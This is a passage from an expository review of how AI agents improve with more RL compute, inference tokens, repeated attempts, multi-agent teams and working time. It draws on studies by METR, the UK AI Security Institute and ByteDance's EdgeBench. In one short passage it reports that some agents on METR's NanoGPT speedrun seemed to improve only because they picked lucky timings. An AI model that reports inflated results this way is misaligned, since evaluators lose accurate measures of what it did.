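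A gap of 224 Elo corresponds to odds of 10^(224/400) = 10^0.56, or about 3.6 to 1, which is a win rate of 78%. Another tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 3.6 again, giving about 13 to 1, or 93%. The odds of outscoring a fixed rival therefore grow as C^0.56. Doubling the compute gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1, a win rate of 60%.

The next table compares the forecasts with the results. Compute is shown as a multiple of the largest runs used to fit the performance law. At 10 times the compute, the achieved rating is an estimate of the best any model size could reach. At 100 times, the team trained only the model size chosen using their law, with ten random starts.

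| Game | Compute | Forecast Elo | Achieved Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10× | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 100× | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10× | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100× | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the compute, both agents fell about 80 Elo short of the forecast, so an agent exactly on the forecast line would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time. This is a good forecast by the standards of RL. The Craftax agent scored 54.0%, more than double the previous published record of 20.6%, but it played 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the previous record holder.

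Among agents sized according to the law, the last tenfold increase in training compute added about 210 Elo in StarPilot, where the law implied 241, and only about 123 in Craftax, where it implied 224. The shortfall could be the beginning of a plateau, or it could come from poor settings, since nobody searched for better ones at that scale. One tenfold increase is too little evidence to distinguish these explanations.

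As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, Elo is also limited because it ranks agents against one another and has no direct connection to the task. A developer could know that the next agent will outscore the current one on 78% of levels and still not know whether it will finish the game. In CoinRun, the odds are of success at the task, which is closer to what someone who needs a task done would want to forecast.

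### When a larger model is temporarily worse

Although the trend in Craftax was smooth, the ranking of larger and smaller models reversed twice as compute increased. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, the smaller one did better with three times as much compute, and the larger one led again at 10^15 operations. Because of this, Zheng and colleagues left the 10^14 runs out of their Craftax fit for the settings.

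The researchers traced the reversal to the order in which agents learn skills. Fighting enemies is a relatively easy way to earn rewards. Entering the dungeon on the second level earns more but is harder, because rock surrounds the entrance. Agents of both sizes first learned to fight. At around 3 × 10^14 operations, they learned to reach the dungeon and stopped fighting on the way because they no longer needed to. Extra capacity was of little use because the agents were replacing one skill with another. The smaller model needs less compute per frame, so it had the advantage of seeing more of the game for the same total compute.

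The researchers conjecture that this results from ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Success rates for the two skills changed in the way this explanation predicts. They conclude that arbitrary RL environments need not have a scaling law. A game's designer could arrange rewards so that each new skill displaces an old one, and progress in that game need not be smooth. In Craftax the trend recovered, but a developer who had stopped at 3 × 10^14 operations might have concluded that larger models don't help.

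None of these single-player experiments used a transformer. Zheng and colleagues used convolutional networks, which process an image by applying small filters across it. Hilton and colleagues did too for most games, but used an LSTM for the strategy game Dota 2. Agents can therefore improve predictably with compute without a transformer, although the exponent may depend on the network.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning for language models

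Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying RL on language models, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems. They fitted a log-sigmoid to each run to tell whether a change to the training recipe raised the model's performance ceiling or only helped the model approach it faster. The table gives their main results.

| Change to training | Ceiling | Speed |
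|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Faster |
| Longer reasoning, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each batch | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Higher in the early recipe | No clear gain |
| CISPO instead of DAPO as the loss function | Higher in the early recipe | Faster in the final recipe |
| Generating answers continuously during training | About the same | Much faster |
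| Different ways of normalising rewards | About the same | Little change |
| More attempts per problem, fewer problems | About the same | Little change |

The loss function determines how much the model learns from each token of its attempts. Under DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once the token's probability has shifted beyond a set range, while CISPO limits the token's weight but lets the model keep learning from it. The larger model, Llama-4 Scout, passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining and RL are not simply substitutes, because RL went better and had a higher ceiling when it started from a larger pretrained model.

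Several of these changes are easy to misjudge from short runs. Larger batches and longer reasoning perform worse than the alternatives at first and overtake them only later. Khatri and colleagues argue that a developer should estimate the whole curve before choosing a recipe.

They combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling. Switching back to DAPO barely changed the ceiling, even though switching away from DAPO had raised it substantially in the earlier recipe, so the effect of one choice evidently depends on the others. Repeated runs of the same recipe also gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02 in either direction. These results make it hard to attribute a ceiling to any one component, let alone to the transformer.

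The fitted curves also predicted the continuation of long runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extended a single run to two or three times the compute, so they were less demanding than the forecasts for StarPilot and Craftax, which covered new runs at 10 and 100 times the compute.

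The main scores came from 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and may not carry over to other tasks. Runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems after their scores on outside tests had stagnated. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on agentic tasks to future work. Cheng and colleagues test planning, which is slightly closer to agentic tasks. Their forecasts at up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more on coding and planning because training was noisier there.

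### Is reinforcement learning too expensive to scale?

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) argues that RL on language models improves performance predictably, but too slowly to be worth scaling. Ord starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using roughly 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using roughly 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for RL is half as steep, Ord reasons that RL would need 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%.

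A later chart for o3, the next major model in the series, is consistent with this estimate. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Converting both charts into odds gives a similar exponent. The odds of a correct answer grow as roughly C^0.3, so ten times the RL compute roughly doubles them. In CoinRun, the same increase multiplied the odds by 2.5 to 3. Ord's evidence is therefore compatible with a regular power law, and his objection is to how much compute each improvement requires.

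Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Citing Jones and the research group Epoch AI, Ord took such a step to be worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, and squared that to get about a million times the RL compute. The result depends heavily on the inference estimate. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the compute used for search during play. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would replace about 225 times the search compute (15²), and squaring that gives about 50,000 times the RL compute, which is still a lot but only a twentieth of Ord's figure.

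Increasing RL has so far improved models at little extra cost because RL began as a small share of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In Ord's example, RL for o1 adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, and a tenfold increase for o3 brings this to 10%. Total training cost rises by only about 9%, while getting the same gain without more RL would require three times as many tokens each time the model is used. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase at the other leading companies, after which most gains would have to come from longer reasoning.

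Ord suggests the cause is that RL extracts little information from each unit of compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas RL may give it a single reward after thousands of tokens. Ord estimates the difference at more than 10,000-fold.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant handicap would move the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it less steep. The handicap would have to grow during training, which could happen if attempts get longer. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the compute yields only ten times as many rewards. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number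 of rewards, this alone halves the slope. A developer could partly remedy this by limiting how fast attempts lengthen, at least on tasks that don't need long ones.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted that extra inference often improves performance more than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was weak. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. Better methods may already have changed the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common older method, though the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3.

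Epoch AI also argued that RL allows models to do tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible before, including many of METR's. I find this the more serious objection to Ord's exchange rate. Using 10,000 times the RL compute can be equivalent to using 100 times the inference compute only if both can bring the model to the same score. If inference alone levels off at 40% and RL raises that limit to 70%, no amount of inference can match the RL. Ord derived his comparison from scores that extra inference could still improve, where this problem doesn't arise.

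Both sides agree that RL works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so harder tasks also cost more to run. Epoch AI replied that such costs don't last, because the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Falling prices help people who can wait, but a developer trying to extend what the most capable agents can do still has to pay the initial price.

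Agents kept improving after Ord's essay, as METR's estimate of nearly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 indicates. That doesn't show how well RL scales, because companies seldom publish how much RL compute they used, and they were improving their recipes, harnesses and training tasks at the same time. A fair test would hold the recipe fixed, increase RL compute by at least a hundredfold, and measure success on new agentic tasks at several inference budgets. It would also need enough varied training environments, because a shortage could flatten the curve even if the learning method still had room to improve.

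## How much do more tokens, more attempts and more agents help?

Developers and users can get better results from a trained model by using more inference compute, the computation a model does while working on a task. They can let one attempt run longer (serial scaling), make several independent attempts (parallel scaling), or divide the task among several agents. How much this helps depends on the kind of task and on whether the agent or its user can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

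### Longer attempts

Many published scores come from a single attempt with a modest limit on tokens. To find out what models can do beyond such limits, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, set limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than the usual defaults. Their paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reports results on five benchmarks for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. It also includes earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which bring the total to twelve models.

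TerminalBench tests models on command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro on changes to real software, and FrontierMath on hard mathematics problems, for which they can use code. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions in many subjects, and HealthBench contains medical queries for the model to answer. The models had no tools on HLE and HealthBench, so these two benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to act.

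Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. When the context grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. An attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

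The table shows the average gain between the top of the usual range of budgets and the largest budget tested. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
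| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger token budgets add little on the two software benchmarks. On TerminalBench, the gain is small mainly because some evaluators already allow almost as many tokens as the new limit. Each tenfold increase in tokens raises scores on TerminalBench nearly as much as on FrontierMath. This comparison is rough because the researchers had to convert TerminalBench's time limits into tokens, and because the gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied widely between models.

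The researchers counted a curve as levelled off if its slope over the last doubling of the token budget was less than one point per tenfold increase. By this standard, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HLE, no model levelled off before 64,000 tokens, but five of the six levelled off before 5 million when they received no feedback.

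A model's score can level off as it uses more tokens because it is stuck or because it has almost finished the task. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still improving at the end. Of the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the attack and had little left to gain. The harness can also make scores level off. Without feedback, over 90% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and only a few ran out of tokens. An attempt that stops at 2 million tokens can't improve with a budget of 10 million, so these results show where the models ran out of new answers under this harness.

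### What newer models gain from a large budget

A newer model might score higher because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, solves them more consistently, or solves tasks that older models couldn't. McFadyen and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at individual tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analyzed. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the growth came mostly from harder tasks. Later models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

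Efficiency improved less consistently. Later models used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath and HLE.

If newer models were only more efficient, their curves would have the same shape as the old ones, shifted to the left on a logarithmic axis, and an older model could catch up by using more tokens. Greater reach suggests that the ceiling has also risen. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. This supports Epoch AI's argument that training can make tasks possible that extra inference alone could not. It doesn't prove it, because an older model that fails a task with 10 million tokens might solve it with 100 million. The FrontierMath result also rests on only twelve problems, which are public and may have been in the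 newer models' training data.

Testing models with a small fixed token budget can therefore understate progress, because two models may perform similarly at 100,000 tokens but very differently at 10 million.

### Smooth totals, abrupt tasks

A benchmark's overall success rate often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of serial tokens. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues call this a new scaling law in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* and explain it by looking at individual tasks. Successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success on that task follows a steep S-curve. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found the same shape when it capped a single agent's output length. Accuracy was near zero below the length a solution needs, rose sharply around that length, and then levelled off.

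The overall success rate still follows a straight line if the tasks' thresholds are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale. Suppose 15 of 100 tasks become solvable between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, another 15 between 1 and 10 million, and another 15 between 10 and 100 million. The success rate then rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. The slope depends on which tasks the evaluators chose as well as on the model, and the line ends once the model has solved every task it can.

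Jorgensen and colleagues use a random walk, in which each move goes forwards or backwards partly by chance, to describe the curve for a single task. A simple version with made-up numbers shows how this produces a steep curve. Suppose a task requires 100 steps of net progress, and each action gains a step with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4. The agent gains 0.2 steps per action on average, so it needs about 500 actions. Over that many actions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and about 80% of attempts take between 370 and 640 actions. The agent therefore goes from almost always failing with a budget of 300 actions to almost always succeeding with 800.

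Repeated attempts have no such threshold. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the middle 80% of cases need between about 10 and about 230 attempts. The top of that range is more than 20 times the bottom, compared with less than 2 times for the random walk. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, the random walk's narrow spread is what distinguishes serial scaling from parallel scaling.

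The same toy model suggests how a task can be out of reach however long the agent works. If the chance of a forward step is 0.49 instead of 0.6, the agent tends to drift backwards and, even with no limit on steps, finishes only about 2% of attempts. A modest improvement in the underlying AI model could therefore turn a task the agent almost never finishes into one it reliably completes.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tasks a new model unlocks are hard to predict. This makes sense if older models never solve those tasks. An agent that drifts backwards scores zero whether it drifts slowly or quickly, so even many failures give little evidence of how close a model came.

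Comparing models turned out to be much easier. The full evaluation took five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with only 20 attempts cut off at 1 million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in total. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible curves and gives more weight to those that fit the results. A cut-off attempt is still informative, because it counts against any curve on which the agent would probably have finished by then. But forecasting which tasks models will finish with 50 million tokens is harder than ranking the models, and Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will still need to keep raising serial budgets.

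### More attempts, and the problem of choosing among them

Repeated attempts are most useful when something can recognise a success, such as a set of software tests. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. As METR recounts in a review of ways to measure agents, coverage kept rising as k increased by four orders of magnitude. The rise was often roughly log-linear, and Brown's team modelled it with an exponentiated power law:

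coverage = exp(−a·k^−b)

Here a and b are positive constants, so the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power of k. With a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, for example, coverage is 20% after one attempt, 53% after 10, 78% after 100 and 90% after 1,000. METR's review also mentions AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests. Its accuracy rose by about five points per tenfold increase in attempts, from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

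Coverage measures what a user could obtain with a perfect way of checking answers. Brown and colleagues found that without one, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer in 97% of cases, but as the number of votes grows, the wrong answer becomes more and more likely to win. Voting removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, as averaging did in the experiment by Hägele and colleagues. Its accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common answer.

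The other method uses a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Extra attempts produce more right answers, but also more wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps models to know whether an answer is right. On HLE, letting models resubmit added 25 points when the harness told them whether they were correct, but only 9 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded. For TerminalBench and FrontierMath, a likely reason is that models can run code and check much of their own work.

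Even the results without feedback were scored leniently, because any right answer earned credit, including one the model later abandoned. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using another language model to choose the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so choosing may become easier as models get better at judging answers.

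The researchers also asked whether a fixed total budget is better spent on one long attempt or ten shorter ones. The table shows success rates at each benchmark's largest budget. Ten attempts count as a success if any of them succeeds. For HealthBench, success means scoring above the median of all attempts.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten do better |
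|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helps even at small budgets on questions that a model can answer in a few thousand tokens. On tasks that need long work in one environment, it helps only near the largest budgets tested. This is because the success rate on an individual task rises steeply around the number of tokens the task needs. If a task needs 3 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million each will nearly all fail, while one attempt of 10 million will probably succeed.

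On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their budget into short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt. Throughout the comparison, the researchers estimated how short attempts would do from records of long ones. METR notes in its review that this works only if an agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects, but an agent that knew it had little time might take a more direct route.

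### Several agents on one task

Agents that share a task have to tell one another what they have found, while agents making independent attempts do not. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when sharing a task helps more than the extra communication hurts. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six agentic benchmarks.

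In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns work and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team discuss the task as equals, and a hybrid team has both a leader and some direct discussion. A whole team had the same maximum number of turns as a single agent, so each member had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

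| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
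| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on BrowseComp-Plus (35%) and WorkBench (66%). Across all results, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. The differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are uncertain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

Records of the runs show why finance and crafting differ so much. When a team assesses a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while others study the company's filings and the effect on its operations, and the leader combines their findings. Making a wall in PlanCraft takes three turns: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A centralised team had separate agents research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and messages between the agents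 used up much of the budget.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this by treating a task as a graph of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. A coordinator starts new agents on whichever steps are ready. If the steps form a single chain, only one is ever ready, so extra agents have nothing to do. More generally, if a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can finish at most ten times as fast as one.

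Kim and colleagues also fitted a scaling formula to their results. It predicts performance from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and many measurements of how the agents coordinated. On combinations left out of the fit, it explained 37% of the variation in scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A formula with only ability, tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measurements added almost nothing. Neither formula is nearly as precise as the scaling laws for pretraining.

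The full formula was better at choosing a structure, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the result does not show how well it would choose for a new kind of task. The researchers also derive a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is uncertain because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on WorkBench, even though single agents already solved 63% of its tasks.

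### Can large swarms solve harder problems?

Developers now run swarms of hundreds or thousands of agents, far more than the small teams in those experiments. Ord, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, treats a swarm as another form of inference scaling. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that running ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

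If that rate held, a million agents would help as much as giving one agent between about 700 and 16,000 times as many tokens. On a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in one agent's tokens raises the score by the same amount. A million agents would raise it by three to four times that amount, while a millionfold increase in one agent's tokens would raise it by six times. Nobody has shown that the rate holds at this scale.

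The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the returns are worse than this on hard problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents mainly provide speed, because they can solve many problems at once. They help much less with harder problems, where the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, assume large benefits from running many copies in parallel. Naam finds that the gains measured in experiments are far smaller, and that the gap reaches several orders of magnitude when both are extended to a billion agents. Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, although the company may have used many of those tokens for other work.

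Naam admits that the data are sparse and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the conclusion. Extrapolating from small experiments to a billion agents is risky for both sides. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the introduction to Naam's essay mentions this as a possible counterexample. Without a comparison to a single agent given the same number of tokens, it is hard to know how much the size of the swarm contributed.

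Clark draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence of diminishing returns, arguing that swarms work well enough to make an intelligence explosion more likely. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Ord considers how many single-agent tokens a swarm can replace, and by that measure a three- to fivefold return on ten times the agents is substantial. Naam is interested in how much harder a problem a swarm can solve, and the same return looks small by that measure if success rises only with the logarithm of tokens.

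Agents may also be getting better at working together. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and imposed a fixed structure on every task. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected people to need to design teams of agents as carefully as companies, but found that newer models organise the work themselves. An agent that can decide when to work alone could avoid the losses on PlanCraft. Mollick's evidence comes from using the products, though, and a controlled comparison with the newer models would be more informative.

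### At what cost do people overtake agents?

Spending per task has risen with each generation of models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible reasons. Developers may be spending more on tasks of the same size, which makes agents more expensive relative to people. Or agents may be taking on larger tasks, which doesn't make them relatively more expensive, because people would also cost more for those tasks.

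METR (2026) proposed a way to make this comparison directly, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure suits open-ended problems where the score can keep improving, whereas METR's time horizon records only success or failure on tasks of a known length.

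METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that each further 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. This cost had stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

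METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each over five days to improve on the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their solutions repeatedly, so the agents had been selecting lucky timings. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

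The newer agents' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. METR estimates that humans' gains grow linearly with spending. A logarithmic curve that starts above a rising straight line must eventually fall below it, so an agent can have a modest horizon even if more spending always improves its results.

Running the agent twice won't necessarily double the gain either. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run will mostly look for improvements the first already found. The agents spent much of their time adjusting numerical settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. The maintainer's favourite was a redesign of how the program loads its data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining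 where the training time went.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Raising what people would need to spend on a 1% cut from $1,000 to $10,000 raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, from $120 to $14,400. GPT-5.5 ranks slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at $1,000, with a horizon of $160, but behind it at the two higher costs. For comparison, METR puts the value of all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The agents were also wasteful, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks cheaper experiments would not greatly change the horizon or the largest gain.

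These results are already somewhat dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the runs did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 spends less effort on dead ends and checks its work more reliably. METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, because the two curves will no longer cross once agents achieve more than people at every budget. It will then make more sense to report how many dollars an agent needs for each 1% improvement, as METR now does for people.

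## How do agents improve over hours of work in one environment?

METR's speedrun showed how a few agents improved on a single problem. To look for a general pattern, ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, ran five models for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. *EdgeBench* (July 2026), the resulting study, reports that the average score follows a log-sigmoid in working time. If this pattern holds, a developer could use an agent's first few hours of work to estimate how much a longer run would raise its score.

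### Twelve hours of feedback

The tasks come from six areas. The table gives average scores out of 100 after 12 hours for the strongest and weakest of the five models.

| Area | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Finding the source of groundwater pollution | 48.5 | 30.0 |
| Software | 36 | Rewriting the version-control program git | 67.4 | 43.0 |
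| Optimisation | 19 | Routing delivery vehicles | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | Setting risk budgets for a fund | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Proving a case of Fermat's Last Theorem in machine-checkable form | 55.0 | 14.1 |
| Games | 8 | Playing the dungeon game NetHack | 39.3 | 16.9 |

ByteDance built over 90% of the tasks from scratch, according to its announcement of *EdgeBench*. Human experts worked an average of 57 hours per task on those for which it recorded their time.

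An agent gets feedback in two loops. In the inner loop, it edits files in its own workspace, runs programs and reads the results. In the outer loop, it submits its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, often with details such as which tests failed. The agent can submit many times, within limits, and its score at any point is its best so far. If it tries to stop early, the harness prompts it to continue. The other three models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. Each model had three runs per task, which gives 402 curves per model.

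Individual runs improve unevenly. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. The judge had identified the account of how the two black holes moved as the weakest part of the solution, and the agent worked on that part until it improved.

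### The fitted curve

Averaged over all the tasks, the scores follow the log-sigmoid

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

where t is now the number of hours worked, Smax is again the ceiling, tmid the time at which the score reaches half of it, and b the steepness. The curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation over time for every model.

Claude Opus 4.8's published averages, for example, rise from 39.0 after 2 hours to 51.3 after 12. A curve with b = 1, a ceiling of 54.8 and a midpoint of 49 minutes comes within about 0.2 points of all six published values. (These parameters come from a simple fit to those six values, while ByteDance's own fit used fuller curves.) After 2 hours, the agent has gained 2.5 times as many points as it has left to gain before reaching the ceiling. This ratio doubles each time the hours double, reaching 5 after 4 hours and 10 after 8.

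ByteDance also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of each run and used it to forecast the rest. GPT-5.4's scores deviated from the forecast, possibly because it had more service interruptions in the second half. Forecasting these later hours is a fairly easy test because scores change little. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no further progress would have missed by only about three points. Selected runs of 28 and 72 hours are a harder test, and they followed a curve of the same form.

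### Why progress might take this shape

The ByteDance researchers derive the curve from a model of how an agent makes progress. They divide a task's score into many small units, such as passing one test or proving one lemma. Each unit is either locked or unlocked, and x is the unlocked share of the attainable score, S/Smax.

Unlocked units help the agent unlock others. Once a program runs, for instance, the agent can start finding its bugs. The researchers assume that a locked unit opens at a rate proportional to the total help it receives from the unlocked ones. They also assume that this help is well mixed, so that any group of unlocked units helps any group of locked units in proportion to the sizes of both groups. The rate of progress is then proportional to the unlocked share times the locked share:

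dx/du = b·x(1 − x)

The simplest models of epidemics use the same equation. Growth is slow at first because few people can pass on the infection, and slow at the end because few are left to catch it.

Here u measures how far the agent has advanced through levels of difficulty, and the researchers still have to relate it to time. They assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a fixed factor. An agent that searches at a steady pace then advances in proportion to the logarithm of the time spent, so u can be replaced by ln t:

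dx/d(ln t) = b·x(1 − x)

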